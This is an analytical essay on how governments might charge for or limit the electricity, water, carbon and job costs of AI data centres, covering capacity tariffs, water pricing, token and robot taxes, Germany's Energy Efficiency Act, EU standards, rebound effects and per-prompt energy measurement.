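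In PJM, other customers are probably paying more because of data centres today, even if growth lowered average prices in some states a few years ago. Tariffs like Ohio's make a data centre pay for the lines that serve it, but they do nothing about the higher price of capacity from existing power stations. The Ratepayer Protection Act would have had the same gap, since it covered only upgrades. To close it, regulators would have to make new data centres pay for their own additional capacity, bring new power stations online, or agree to reduce their demand when supply is short.

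### Charging for water

A water charge could follow the same principles, but an ordinary price per litre would have little effect. If the 100 MW site had a PUE of 1.2 and a WUE of 1.5, it would use about 1.1 billion litres a year. At $2 per thousand litres, it would pay $2.2 million for water, against $88 million for electricity at 10 cents per kWh. Doubling the water price would raise the combined bill by about 2%. Few operators would change their cooling system to avoid that increase, especially if the alternative used much more electricity.

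The larger cost to a town is often building capacity for peak demand. The site would use 3 million litres on an average day, but if it needed 9 million in a heatwave, the town would have to build for 9 million. A charge based on the busiest day would put that cost on the operator and give it a reason to store water or switch to dry cooling at the peak. The town could also require a minimum payment for several years, as AEP Ohio does, so that it is not left paying for oversized pipes if the data centre closes.

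Neither charge covers the harm of emptying a reservoir or an aquifer. To cover it, the price of water would have to rise as water became scarcer, but many public water suppliers set prices only to recover their costs. Where a river has no legal right to its own water, no one charges on its behalf for what is taken. The harm is also harder to estimate than the harm from carbon, because it varies with the place and the season.

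### Taxes on computing, tokens and robots

Some people would also charge for the jobs that AI replaces. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates suggested in 2017 that a robot doing a factory worker's job should be taxed at a similar level to the worker. In 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested a "token tax" that would give the government perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from their models. Tokens are small pieces of text that language models process, and providers usually charge by the token. A tax on computing would instead apply to the use of chips.

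Lost jobs fit Pigou's rule less well than smoke does. When an insurer replaces claims staff with a cheaper system, the staff lose wages, but the insurer's owners or customers gain from the lower costs. Economists usually treat such losses as a question of how income is distributed, and prefer to deal with them through unemployment insurance and general taxes. Outsiders also bear costs, including lost income tax and higher benefit payments. Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi argue in *Inefficient Automation* that firms automate too quickly when displaced workers cannot borrow to get through a long spell of retraining or unemployment, so slowing automation can make the economy more efficient.

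There is also a case for correcting a tax bias towards automation. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the United States taxed labour at over 25% and equipment and software at about 5%. Under those rates, a company may replace a worker with a machine that is no better or cheaper before tax, because it pays less tax on the machine. A government could correct this by taxing capital more or labour less, without having to define what counts as a robot.

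The standard objection dates from 1971, when Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, a government should avoid taxing the inputs that businesses buy from one another, because such taxes distort how firms produce things. It should instead tax income or consumption and redistribute the money. Later models that relax those conditions support a modest tax. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), by Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning, puts the best tax on robots at between 1% and 3.7% of their value. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), by João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, also supports a tax, but the best rate in its model falls to zero once workers who are too far into their careers to change occupation have left the labour market.

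These models mostly describe machines that do routine work. An AI system that could do nearly every job would change the calculation, because it would leave fewer occupations for the next generation to move into and less labour income to tax.

A token tax would also be a poor way to protect jobs. Suppose the insurer pays 2 cents for each of its 10 million requests, or $200,000 a year. A 3% tax would add $6,000. If the model let the insurer cut ten jobs that cost $60,000 each, it would save $600,000 in staff costs, so the tax would not deter it. An insurer that used the same number of requests to help its existing staff would pay the same tax. The tax makes more sense as a way to raise money, perhaps to support people who lose work, than as a charge for the harm.

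A charge on job losses themselves, closer to what Gates had in mind, would require someone to count the jobs each system had replaced, which is one of the figures the insurer cannot enter in its own ledger. It would also encourage companies to automate quietly by leaving posts empty when people retire.

A tax on computing would be easier to measure, and it would reach companies that run downloaded models on their own machines and so buy no tokens from a provider. But it would fall equally on chips used for drug discovery and chips used to replace call-centre staff. It would also tax an inefficient model more heavily than an efficient one that replaced just as many people. A general tax on profits or capital would raise money with fewer of these problems, and there is little evidence for any special AI tax beyond a small, temporary one.

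### Who ends up paying, and where data centres go

A carbon charge is partly meant to be passed on to users, though this is a common complaint about charges. If a model that uses more energy costs more, the insurer has a reason to choose another. For text, however, the amounts would be tiny, and an insurer with a $200,000 bill might not notice them. Using the processor energy that Luccioni and colleagues measured, the charge on 10 million requests at 7.6 cents per kWh would be about $2,600 for Command-R Plus and about $14 for the small Gemma model.

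The operator would notice a carbon charge of $67 million a year, but might not reduce its computing much. If the chips and building of a 100 MW site cost $3 billion and last five years, that is $600 million a year, and electricity adds $88 million. The charge would then raise total costs by about 10%. A company expecting large profits from AI would probably still build, but it would have good reason to look for cleaner power. People who want less AI would need a much higher charge or a limit on the amount of computing.

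Moving computing to another state or country is a more serious way to avoid a carbon charge. If the 100 MW site moved to a grid that emitted 0.6 kg per kWh, its emissions would rise from about 350,000 tonnes to 526,000. The European Union's border charge on carbon covers goods such as steel and cement, so a European insurer can send its requests to an American data centre without paying it.

Relocation is less of a problem when charges cover local costs. If a town asks a data centre to pay for a new water main and loses it to a town that already has a main and plenty of water, the first town has avoided a bad deal. But it also loses tax revenue and construction work, which nearby towns also want. Many American states instead exempt data centres from sales tax on their equipment. They could end these exemptions without estimating the harm from each tonne of emissions or litre of water. A state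 that acted alone would still risk losing projects to its neighbours, so common rules across a region would help more than a perfectly calculated charge in one state.

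## Efficiency standards and limits on building

A charge lets operators decide how much harm to cause, as long as they pay for it. If a data centre is profitable enough, its owner can pay whatever the town charges for water and keep drawing from a nearly empty reservoir, and the money would be little help to the town if it ran out of water. Supporters of limits argue that some harms are too serious to allow at any price, so a government should decide how much harm it will accept and make operators stay within that.

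### Weitzman's test

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when a limit is better than a charge. A regulator who knew exactly what it would cost operators to cut back could get the same result with either, but in practice the regulator has to guess. If the guess is wrong, operators will use more or less than expected under a charge, or spend more or less than expected on complying under a limit. By Weitzman's test, a limit is better when the error in use would do more damage than the error in spending.

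The choice between a charge and a limit depends on how fast the harm from one more unit rises as use grows (h) and how fast the cost of saving one more unit rises as operators cut back (c). If this harm and this cost both rise in straight lines, the expected advantage of a charge over a limit is σ²(c − h) ÷ 2c², where σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about costs. The charge is therefore better when c is greater than h, and the limit is better when c is smaller.

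Suppose data centres take 9 million litres a day from a river in a drought, and the town downstream will run short if they take more than 6 million. The regulator sets a charge that it expects to cut use to 6 million litres, but saving water costs more than it expected, and operators cut their use only to 8 million. The extra 2 million litres could do a lot of harm. A limit of 6 million would protect the town, even if operators had to spend more than expected to meet it.

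Carbon is different because the harm depends on the total that has built up in the atmosphere. The 100 MW data centre in the earlier example emits about 350,000 tonnes a year, roughly one part in 100,000 of the world's emissions, so its last tonne does practically the same harm as its first. If a regulator ordered it to cut 50,000 tonnes and the cuts cost $400 a tonne, the company would spend $400 to prevent harm that the EPA valued at $190. Under a charge of $190 a tonne, it would make the cuts that cost less than that and pay for the remaining emissions. The risk of crossing a threshold, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, is a good reason to limit the world's emissions over decades, but not to fix one site's emissions in one year.

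An overloaded grid is more like the river, because a little too much demand on the coldest evening of the year can cause a blackout.

### The EU's planned minimum standards

The European Commission wants to set minimum standards for new and existing data centres. A draft report from February proposed minimum targets for energy and water efficiency, waste heat reuse and renewable energy (de Briant, 2026, *EU data centers could see key energy performance standards and rating labels*). These would go further than the A to G label, which lets an operator run a G-rated site indefinitely.

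The public consultation closes on 14 December 2026, and the European Commission plans to publish its proposal in the second quarter of 2027. According to the Commission's *Minimum performance standards for EU data centres*, the supporting study began at the end of January 2026 and will take about 24 months. The proposal is therefore due at least six months before the study ends. After the proposal is published, the Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on a law, so binding limits are probably years away.

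In May, four trade associations, including CCIA Europe and EUDCA, asked the Commission to pause this work until it had verified data from several reporting cycles. eco's *Joint industry statement on the European Commission’s work on Minimum Performance Standards* (2026) also criticises the consultants' study for relying on only six to eight interviews. The September consultation partly addresses that criticism. The associations are right that the data is poor, but operators supply it. If standards had to wait for complete reports, operators could delay them by not reporting. The Commission could start with limits that only the worst sites would fail and tighten them as the data improved.

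Jones Day's *Green Data Centers Pioneering Energy Efficiency and Sustainability in the EU* (2026) also describes an EU plan to triple data centre capacity within five to seven years through simpler permits and possible state aid, on condition that sites use energy and water efficiently. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, published on 3 June 2026, aims for an average PUE of 1.15 across the EU's data centres, according to Jones. That is ambitious, but an average does not bind any particular site, so a new data centre at 1.05 could offset an equally large old one at 1.25.

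### Germany's Energy Efficiency Act

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 already sets a binding maximum PUE and requires new data centres to reuse some of their heat. When the act was before parliament, a Bundestag committee report argued that the carbon price alone did not lead many companies to make the efficiency improvements open to them. Data centres that rent out space are a plausible example, because the operator pays for better cooling but the tenants keep the savings if the operator passes the electricity bill on to them.

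In June 2026 the government proposed to relax the act in the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026). Gleiss Lutz's *Data centre update*, a law firm's summary, compares the two versions:

| Duty | 2023 act | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| PUE of sites opened before July 2026 | 1.5 from July 2027, 1.3 from July 2030 | 1.6 from July 2027, 1.4 from July 2030 |
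| PUE of newer sites | 1.2 within two years of opening | 1.2 within four years of opening |
| Energy that newer sites must reuse as heat | 10%, rising to 15% for sites opened from July 2027 and 20% from July 2028 | Same shares, with more exemptions |
| Renewable electricity | 50% now, 100% from January 2027 | 50% now, 100% from January 2030 |

The Bundestag was expected to vote on the draft in November (Burtscher, 2026, *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*). The 2023 limits apply until an amendment takes effect.

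The heat duty could be valuable. A site with 100 MW of computers and a PUE of 1.2 uses 120 MW, so a 20% share would be 24 MW of heat, or about 210,000 MWh a year. That is as much as 14,000 homes would use at 15 MWh each, although some of it would be produced in summer, when homes need little heating. The draft would excuse an operator if the local heat network did not accept an offer of heat at cost within six months, or if a cost-benefit analysis showed that a connection was not reasonable. Gleiss Lutz expects operators to rely on the second exemption often, because places with spare grid capacity tend to lack heat networks. The exemptions are sensible, but they could leave few of the largest AI sites subject to the 20% rule.

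Germany's new public register of data centres gives some idea of how demanding the limits are. Burtscher reports that just over a third of sites already meet the future PUE requirements, while another third have a PUE above 1.5. Sites reuse only about 3% of their energy as heat. Of an estimated 2,000 sites, only 319 reported under their own names and another 166 anonymously. Well-run sites are probably more willing to publish their figures, so sites overall may perform worse than the register suggests. The draft would make this harder to check, because authorities could publish only anonymised totals unless the operator agreed to more.

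The act's fines are also low, at up to €100,000 for breaking the PUE limit. If a site with 50 MW of computers runs at 1.3 instead of 1.2, it uses an extra 5 MW, or about 44,000 MWh a year. At 10 cents per kWh, that electricity costs €4.4 million, and the maximum fine adds only about 2%. A limit with a small fixed fine works much like a small charge, unless the authorities can fine the operator repeatedly or order it to improve the site.

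### Why efficiency standards don't cap total use

Even a well-enforced PUE limit would not stop Germany's data centres from using more electricity. Their average PUE was 1.57 in 2021, according to the Öko-Institut, a German research institute. The government wants to increase the capacity of their computers from about 2 gigawatts to more than 4 by 2030. At a PUE of 1.57, 2 gigawatts of computers need about 3.1 gigawatts in total. If every site improved to 1.2, 4 gigawatts of computers would need 4.8 gigawatts, and even at a perfect PUE of 1.0 they would need 4.

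Greenpeace opposes the German draft partly because AI's demand for computing is growing exponentially, and it wants data centres' efficiency to keep pace. A strict limit would save a useful amount of electricity, but no PUE limit could match exponential growth for long. A site with a PUE of 1.2 can cut its electricity use by at most a sixth by lowering its PUE. Larger savings have to come from better chips and models or from doing less computing.

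### The rebound effect

More efficient chips and models may increase the amount of computing through the rebound effect, in which people use more of something because greater efficiency has made it cheaper. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because they made steam power worth using in more places.

Suppose a new chip halves both the energy and the price of a request. If people send the same number of requests, energy use falls by 50%. If they send 60% more, it falls by only 20%, because 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8. The rebound has then cancelled 60% of the expected saving. If they send three times as many requests as before, energy use rises by half. When efficiency increases total use in this way, it is called Jevons' paradox.

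Sasha Luccioni, Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford applied the idea to AI in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025). They argue that more efficient AI will not necessarily do less environmental harm, because the harm also depends on business incentives, government policy and social habits. A life-cycle assessment of a single model misses these effects, so they want researchers to combine such assessments with social and economic analysis. The paper explains how a rebound could happen but does not measure one.

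Later that year, Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin and colleagues roughly estimated in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that when the price of a language model falls by 1%, its use rises by slightly more than 1% in the short run. They used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service, and concluded that there was limited scope for Jevons' paradox. This is only mildly reassuring, because a 1% rise in use is enough to cancel the whole energy saving if the energy per use falls by the same percentage as the price. The figure for AI as a whole could be lower, since some users of a cheaper model have switched from another one, or higher in the long run, as companies invent new uses for cheap AI.

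The rebound from a PUE limit should be much smaller. Electricity was about 13% of the yearly cost of the 100 MW site in the earlier example, so cutting its electricity use by a fifth would lower its total costs by less than 3%. Even if computing use rose by 2% for every 1% fall in price, nearly four-fifths of the electricity saving would remain.

Some of AI's growth comes from models becoming more useful and would have happened without any gain in efficiency, so rebound is not to blame for all of it. Eric Masanet and colleagues found in *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates* (2020) that the world's data centres did about six and a half times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010 but used only 6% more energy. Efficiency nearly kept up with demand in those years, but it has fallen behind recently, with data centres' electricity use rising 17% in 2025.

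### Moratoria and refused connections

People who want to limit the total therefore try to limit the number of data centres. Many American towns and counties have paused approvals. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year after a developer proposed one near the city's drinking-water wells. Maine's legislature passed a statewide pause on large data centres in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, objecting that it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill. Legislators in other states, including New York and Georgia, have also proposed pauses.

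A temporary ban on building gives a town time to find out how much water it can spare and write rules. But it stops sites that use almost no water along with those that would empty the wells. A cap on the water that all new sites may take on a hot day would address the harm more directly.

Ireland limited grid connections instead. In November 2021 its energy regulator told the grid companies to consider whether a proposed data centre was in an area short of power, could generate its own electricity and could cut its demand when asked. The national grid operator, EirGrid, indicated that it did not expect to connect new data centres around Dublin until 2028. A freeze on new connections can take years to slow demand, because sites that already have connections can grow into the capacity they were promised. Largely for this reason, data centres' share of Ireland's electricity still rose from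 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024.

The regulator replaced this approach in December 2025. New data centres must provide generation or storage that matches their demand, and must eventually cover 80% of their yearly use with electricity from new Irish renewable projects. The generation rule protects the grid at peak times, but it may also encourage operators to burn gas on site.

### The operators' reply

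Operators say that strict limits will drive investment away. eco (2026), a German internet industry association, called the PUE limit of 1.2 for new sites a risk to Germany as a location for digital business. The Öko-Institut reported that new large sites were already routinely reaching 1.3 or lower, and that a site in Belgium averaged 1.09, so 1.2 is clearly achievable for a well-designed building. The limit is harder to meet when a building is half empty. Suppose a site's overheads use a fixed 10 MW plus a tenth of the power its computers use. With 100 MW of computers running, its PUE is 120 ÷ 100 = 1.2, but with only 40 MW running, its PUE is 54 ÷ 40 = 1.35. An operator that rents out space cannot make its tenants fill it, so the draft's four-year allowance seems fair.

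The digital industry association Bitkom adds that PUE is too narrow to be the only measure, and that operators are willing to hand over heat if it costs them nothing but often can't find takers. Both points are reasonable, but the lack of takers is a better reason to build heat networks near data centres than to abandon the duty.

Relocation is a more serious concern with moratoria. When Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022, many developers built across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, where the grid relies far more on coal. Singapore later resumed approvals for a few projects with a PUE of 1.3 or less.

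Operators also complain that they already wait years for a grid connection, and that further conditions will add to the delay. Some limits could shorten the wait. *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, estimated that American power systems could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their maximum yearly consumption at times when supply was tight. The estimate leaves out bottlenecks on local power lines, so some sites would still have to wait. But a limit that applies only when supply is tight would protect the grid and let the data centre run normally for the rest of the year.

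## The case against special environmental and social rules for AI

Germany's PUE limit and Ohio's minimum bill apply to data centres but not to most other large electricity users. Critics of such rules accept that AI imposes costs on outsiders, but argue that the law should treat a tonne of carbon dioxide, a litre of water or a lost job the same whoever is responsible for it.

### One carbon price for everyone

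In 2019 more than 3,500 American economists, including four former heads of the Federal Reserve, signed a statement supporting a carbon tax. They argued that a high enough tax would make less efficient carbon regulations unnecessary. Suppose a steelworks can avoid a tonne of emissions for $30 and a data centre can do it for $150. If both face a tax of $100 a tonne, the steelworks cuts its emissions and the data centre pays the tax. A rule that forces the data centre to cut the tonne instead costs $120 more for the same reduction in emissions.

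The EU already prices carbon from power stations through its Emissions Trading System. A power station must hand in an allowance for every tonne it emits, and the EU limits how many allowances it issues. When a new data centre raises demand for electricity, gas and coal plants need more allowances and the allowance price rises. Another company then finds it cheaper to cut its emissions than to buy allowances, so total emissions stay the same if the cap is fixed. Economists call this the waterbed effect. It also works in reverse, because a PUE limit that saves electricity frees allowances for others to use.

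Perino, Ritz and van Benthem (2019), in *Overlapping Climate Policies*, put this into a formula:

Δe* = (1 − L)(1 − W)Δe

Here Δe is the change in one country's emissions before the carbon price adjusts, and Δe* is the final change across the whole system. L is the share of Δe that other countries in the system offset by changing their own emissions, and W is the share of the remainder that the carbon market offsets through its price. The formula describes national climate policies, but the same arithmetic applies to a new data centre.

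Suppose a 100 MW site adds 280,000 tonnes of emissions at power stations in its own country and 70,000 tonnes at foreign ones that export electricity to it. L is negative because the foreign emissions add to the domestic ones, and its value is −70,000 ÷ 280,000 = −0.25. Before the price adjusts, the increase is 1.25 × 280,000 = 350,000 tonnes. The final increase is zero under a fixed cap, where W is 1, and the full 350,000 tonnes under a simple carbon tax, where W is 0. If W were 0.6, it would be 140,000 tonnes.

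Since a 2018 reform, the EU's emissions trading system has worked as something between a fixed cap and a tax. A reserve absorbs surplus allowances and cancels those above a threshold. If a data centre's electricity uses up allowances that would have been surplus, the EU may cancel fewer, in which case total emissions rise. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026) reports that the EU has cancelled more than 3 billion allowances since 2023, and that negotiators agreed in October to raise the threshold from 400 million to 700 million. The European Parliament backed the deal in November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, according to Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*. With fewer cancellations, the system will probably behave more like a fixed cap, which strengthens the case against special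 rules.

Beyond Fossil Fuels' *SystemOverload Report* (2025) warns that new data centres will significantly raise EU emissions if fossil fuels help to power them. That could well be true of the power sector, but the emissions cap should offset much of the increase elsewhere. The greater danger is political, because governments will come under more pressure to loosen the cap if data centres push up the carbon price. The European Commission had already proposed to stop cancelling allowances indefinitely, as part of its response to high energy prices.

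Outside Europe the argument is much weaker, because most data centres do not face a carbon price like the EU's. Data centres consumed 485 TWh in 2025, including 247 TWh in the United States and 86 TWh in Europe, according to the Öko-Institut's *Climate Divide Data Centers*. The United States has no federal carbon price. California and a group of north-eastern states have their own carbon markets, but *Carbon leakage in AI-driven data center growth?* (Schmid, Coroamă and colleagues, 2025), a study for the German Environment Agency, points out that much of the growth is happening elsewhere. Economists can reply that Congress should price everyone's carbon, and they may be right, but a town or state regulator cannot wait for Congress to do so.

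Carbon prices also leave out local air pollution and water, which many towns sell for less than the cost of the scarcity its use causes. Trading works for carbon dioxide because a tonne does the same harm wherever it is emitted. But running a power station less does not help someone 500 miles away who breathes the exhaust from a data centre's gas turbines. General pollution law can deal with the turbines if the authorities enforce it as quickly as operators install them.

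Some rules that seem special also follow the critics' own principle. For example, a utility may bill a data centre for a power line that serves only that site. Ohio could answer critics who call its minimum bill unfair by applying it to any customer above 25 MW.

### One request beside a car journey

Masley, a former physics teacher, argues in *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment* that individual chatbot requests use so little energy that worrying about them may be a waste of time. He assumes that an average ChatGPT question uses 0.3 watt-hours, enough to run a microwave for one second. Adding a share of training, chip manufacture, cooling and idle time brings emissions to 0.28 grams of carbon dioxide per question, equivalent to driving a car about four feet, or 1/150,000 of an average American's daily emissions. Each question also uses about 2 millilitres of water, mostly at power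 stations. Making a pair of jeans takes as much water as 5.4 million questions.

Hannah Ritchie, head of research at Our World in Data, reached a similar view. Willison (2025), in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?*, quotes her as saying that she stopped worrying about individual use after looking at the data on it.

Some businesses' AI emissions are also small by this comparison. If the insurer's 10 million requests a year resembled Masley's average question, they would cause 2.8 tonnes of emissions a year, less than a fifth of the average American's. Making the insurer trace those emissions through its provider and cloud host could easily cost more than the harm is worth.

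At 0.3 watt-hours each, answering 9 billion questions a day, as many as the world's daily searches, would use about 1 TWh of electricity a year. That is less than 1% of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025, which weakens the usual reply that small amounts add up. Şimşek's *Information is Physical* cites an estimate that running those searches through a service like ChatGPT would take about 10 TWh more electricity a year, but the estimate assumes 2.9 watt-hours per request, close to the old figure derived from a remark by Google's chairman.

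Masley says that personal chatbot use is a tiny fraction of AI's total footprint. The rest includes training, video, AI features inside other products and software agents that work through long tasks. If an agent sent a model 1,000 requests in a working day, and each used ten times as much energy as a short question, it would use 3 kWh, as much as 10,000 short questions. Its emissions would equal about 7% of an average American's daily emissions. A company with thousands of such agents would have a footprint worth measuring.

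People do not always choose to use AI, either. *Artificial intelligence, the earth system, and the law* (du Toit, 2025) points to Adobe's document software and LinkedIn, which invite users to generate text or images whether or not they need to. Advice to individuals has little effect on a company that builds AI into a product by default.

AI as a whole still produces a small part of the world's emissions. Allianz's *Code, carbon, kilowatts* estimates AI's emissions in 2025 at 43 to 60 million tonnes, roughly 0.1% to 0.2% of the 35,000 million or so tonnes that the IEA's *AI and climate change* attributes to fuel combustion. The local burden can be far larger. Masley compares a data centre to a stadium, which strains the grid more than a coffee shop because it serves so many people at once. A stadium's neighbours would still want to know who was paying for the extra power lines, however little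 electricity each spectator used. The small environmental impact of a request is a good reason not to feel guilty about asking a question, but it has little bearing on the rules for a 100 MW site.

### Emissions that AI could avoid

The IEA estimates that AI could cut emissions by about 1,400 million tonnes in 2035, or around 5% of energy-related emissions. It assumes that companies widely adopt existing applications, such as software that runs factories, buildings and transport more efficiently, and it leaves out possible scientific breakthroughs. In the agency's main projection, data centres would emit about 300 million tonnes that year. Even about a fifth of the assumed adoption would therefore save as much as all data centres emit, including those that do no AI work.

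That is a comfortable margin, but the IEA cautions that nothing now under way would ensure such adoption, and that without it the effect could be very small. Data centres use electricity from the day they open, while factories first need sensors and usable data, which somebody has to pay for.

The AI that saves energy also tends to differ from the AI behind most of the growth in data centres. Şimşek lists tools that forecast wind power, manage batteries and schedule irrigation, and contrasts them with large generative models, which Şimşek says have driven the boom. The paper cites a projection in which large generative models use up to 4,600 times as much energy as traditional ones. The fuel that a small forecasting model saves a grid operator is hardly a reason to excuse a video generator from paying for the emissions from its electricity. Under a carbon price, the forecasting tool would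 save its user money, while the video generator would cost more to run.

Some evidence suggests that the savings have not yet outweighed the extra demand for power. A column from RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, reports that emissions per person from power generation rose in areas with more AI, even after allowing for the size of the local economy. Power stations there switched from renewable to non-renewable sources. These local figures would leave out savings elsewhere, such as a shipping company's lower fuel use, so they cannot show whether AI raises or lowers emissions worldwide.

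This argument is also hard to reconcile with the critics' argument about the EU's cap. If a fixed cap cancels out the extra emissions from a data centre, it also cancels out the savings when AI helps a European power station or steelworks burn less fuel. AI would make the cap cheaper to meet, but it would lower total emissions only if governments then tightened the cap.

### Compliance costs and relocation

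Industry bodies say that special rules raise costs and send investment abroad. Achim Berg, then president of Bitkom, predicted that Germany's planned efficiency act would "drive data centers out of Germany" (E-3 Magazine's *Data Center Exodus* (2023)). His successor, Ralf Wintergerst, argues in Euro Security's *Bitkom* that data centres not built in Europe will go where energy is cheaper and environmental standards are often lower. CCIA Europe made a similar prediction about the EU label.

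The forecasts do not show the exodus that Berg predicted. Clean Energy Wire reports that German data centres' electricity use could double by 2030, and Blackburne and Dlin (2025) report that demand across Europe will almost double, about the same pace as the IEA projects for the world. These forecasts count against Berg's prediction as stated, but they do not prove that the rules were harmless, because German data centres' electricity use might have grown faster without the act.

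Electricity prices seem to matter more than environmental rules in deciding where data centres are built. Schmid and colleagues estimate that German data centres spent about €2 billion on electricity in 2022, and would have spent about €750 million at average American industrial prices. Rises in the EU carbon price between 2018 and 2021 accounted for at most €220 million of the German bill. Without those rises, the bill would still have been more than twice the American figure. Speakers at a 2025 carbon market conference also blamed electricity prices for keeping the data centre boom out of the EU, according to Carbon Pulse's *CFEL25* (2025).

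Even large price differences may not move much computing. An expert told Schmid and colleagues that Europe's energy crisis of 2022 and 2023 had not caused a major shift to rented data centres outside Europe. Energy made up only about 6% of the cost of developing GPT-4 and 4% for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and companies often care more about getting a grid connection quickly. Schmid and colleagues expect carbon pricing to cause moderate relocation. But they found no earlier research on such relocation of data centres and relied partly on evidence from other industries, where an OECD analysis found that increased emissions abroad offset about 13% of domestic cuts.

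Reporting is a much smaller burden than a carbon price. Schmid and colleagues judge that the EU's reporting and audit duties raise operating costs only marginally. Bitkom (2026) complains that the German rules go well beyond EU law, but says that the reporting duties come from the EU directive. An operator could therefore avoid Germany's PUE limit by moving from Frankfurt to Paris, but not the reporting duties.

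The claim that reporting favours large firms is stronger, because much of the cost is the same whatever a site's size. If a yearly report cost $50,000, it would add about 0.1% to the $42 million electricity bill of the 60 MW site in the Californian example. A 500 kW site running at 80% of capacity would spend about $350,000 on electricity, so the report would add 14%. This is a good reason for California's 10 MW threshold for energy reports, or for a very short form for small sites, but a poor one for excusing the largest operators.

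Large companies do not behave as if strict rules protected them from competition. *Wirtschaftsministerium sägt am Energieeffizienz-Gesetz* (Eberhardt, 2026), an investigation for two German campaign groups, accuses the economy ministry of serving big technology companies by weakening Germany's energy efficiency act.

### Lost jobs and the welfare state

Machines have replaced workers for centuries, and most governments do not make spreadsheet sellers account for lost bookkeeping jobs. New work has usually appeared too. David Autor and colleagues found in *New Frontiers* that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

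General welfare policy also has a practical advantage. If an insurer lays off a claims handler, an unemployment office can pay benefits without finding out whether the cause was a language model, a recession or a cheaper competitor. A colleague whose job moves to a foreign call centre needs the same help and has just as much right to it.

In practice, general help often falls short. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs when their firms shrank were still earning about 25% less six years later. Most American states pay unemployment benefits for no more than 26 weeks. But workers who lose their jobs for reasons other than AI face the same gap, so it is a better argument for improving insurance and retraining than for a rule about AI. The case for the general approach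 is stronger, provided governments pay for the help.

The case against special rules is less convincing for wrongful decisions. Discrimination law applies whether a person or a model rejects a loan application, but an applicant who is unaware that a model was involved may not know what evidence to ask for. A duty to disclose the model's use would help people enforce the general law.

### Disagreements about facts and about fairness

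Better evidence could settle several of these disputes. Researchers can estimate how many allowances the EU's reserve will cancel, measure the electricity that agents use, and check whether factories adopt the tools in the IEA's estimate. They could also compare where operators build before and after a country changes its rules, since both sides have very little data on relocation.

People could agree on all of those figures and still disagree about who should pay. If an old steelworks and a new data centre draw the same amount of water from the same river, some people would charge both equally, while others would charge the data centre more because the town had enough water before it came. Similarly, AI may cut a shipping company's fuel bill while the data centre's neighbours live with the noise and the turbines. Even if the savings are larger than the harm, someone has to decide whether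 the neighbours are owed compensation.

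## Measuring the energy, water and carbon of one model

A data centre's electricity meter records one total for the whole building. Estimating the share used by one model, or by one question to a chatbot, requires dividing that total among everything the building does. Different reasonable ways of dividing it can give very different results.

### From a building's meter to one request

Suppose a data centre with a PUE of 1.2 uses 120 MWh in a day, of which 100 MWh reaches its computers. Model A uses 50 MWh to answer 200 million requests, and model B uses 30 MWh to answer 100 million. The other 20 MWh goes to idle machines, which the operator keeps running in case demand jumps or a server fails. If the operator divides the idle energy in proportion to each model's active use and then adds the overheads, a request to A uses 0.375 watt-hours (Wh) and a request to B uses 0.45 Wh. But if the spare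 machines are there only because A's traffic is unpredictable, the operator might assign all the idle energy to A. A request to A then uses 0.42 Wh and a request to B uses 0.36 Wh, which makes B the more efficient model.

In August 2025 Google published the first measurement from inside a large commercial chatbot service. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, metered the machines that run the company's Gemini assistant and used this formula:

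energy per prompt = Σ(P × t × PUE) ÷ Q

P is a machine's average power, t is the time Google assigned the machine to Gemini, including idle time, and Q is the number of prompts, or user requests. The median text prompt used 0.24 Wh. Of this, the AI chips used 0.14 Wh, the ordinary processors and memory beside them 0.06 Wh, idle machines 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overheads 0.02 Wh.

Many earlier studies counted only the energy used by the AI chips. Elsworth and colleagues got 0.10 Wh when they did the same, using the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres to imitate a well-run laboratory test. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on a server with two Nvidia chips, where readings from the chips alone missed 41–45% of the server's energy.

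The energy for one request also depends on how busy the server is, because a chip can work on many requests at once for little extra power. On Luo and colleagues' server, the energy per token fell by more than two-thirds when 16 requests arrived each second instead of one.

Google's figure is a median, and the company did not publish the average. The median describes a typical prompt well but is a poor basis for calculating total energy use. Elsworth and colleagues chose it because a few very demanding prompts would distort an average, but a total must include the electricity those prompts use. If nine prompts use 0.2 Wh each and a tenth uses 5 Wh, the median is 0.2 Wh and the average is 0.68 Wh, so multiplying the median by the number of prompts would miss over two-thirds of the energy.

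### Sharing out training and chip manufacture

Google's figure also leaves out training, which happens before anyone knows how much people will use the model. If training takes 50 GWh, it adds 0.5 Wh per request over 100 billion requests, twice the energy used to answer a median Gemini prompt. Over a trillion requests, it adds 0.05 Wh. Microsoft says leading AI products answer a few billion queries a day. At two billion a day, a model would reach 100 billion requests in 50 days and a trillion in about 16 months. If the provider replaced it after six months, training would add about 0.14 Wh per request.

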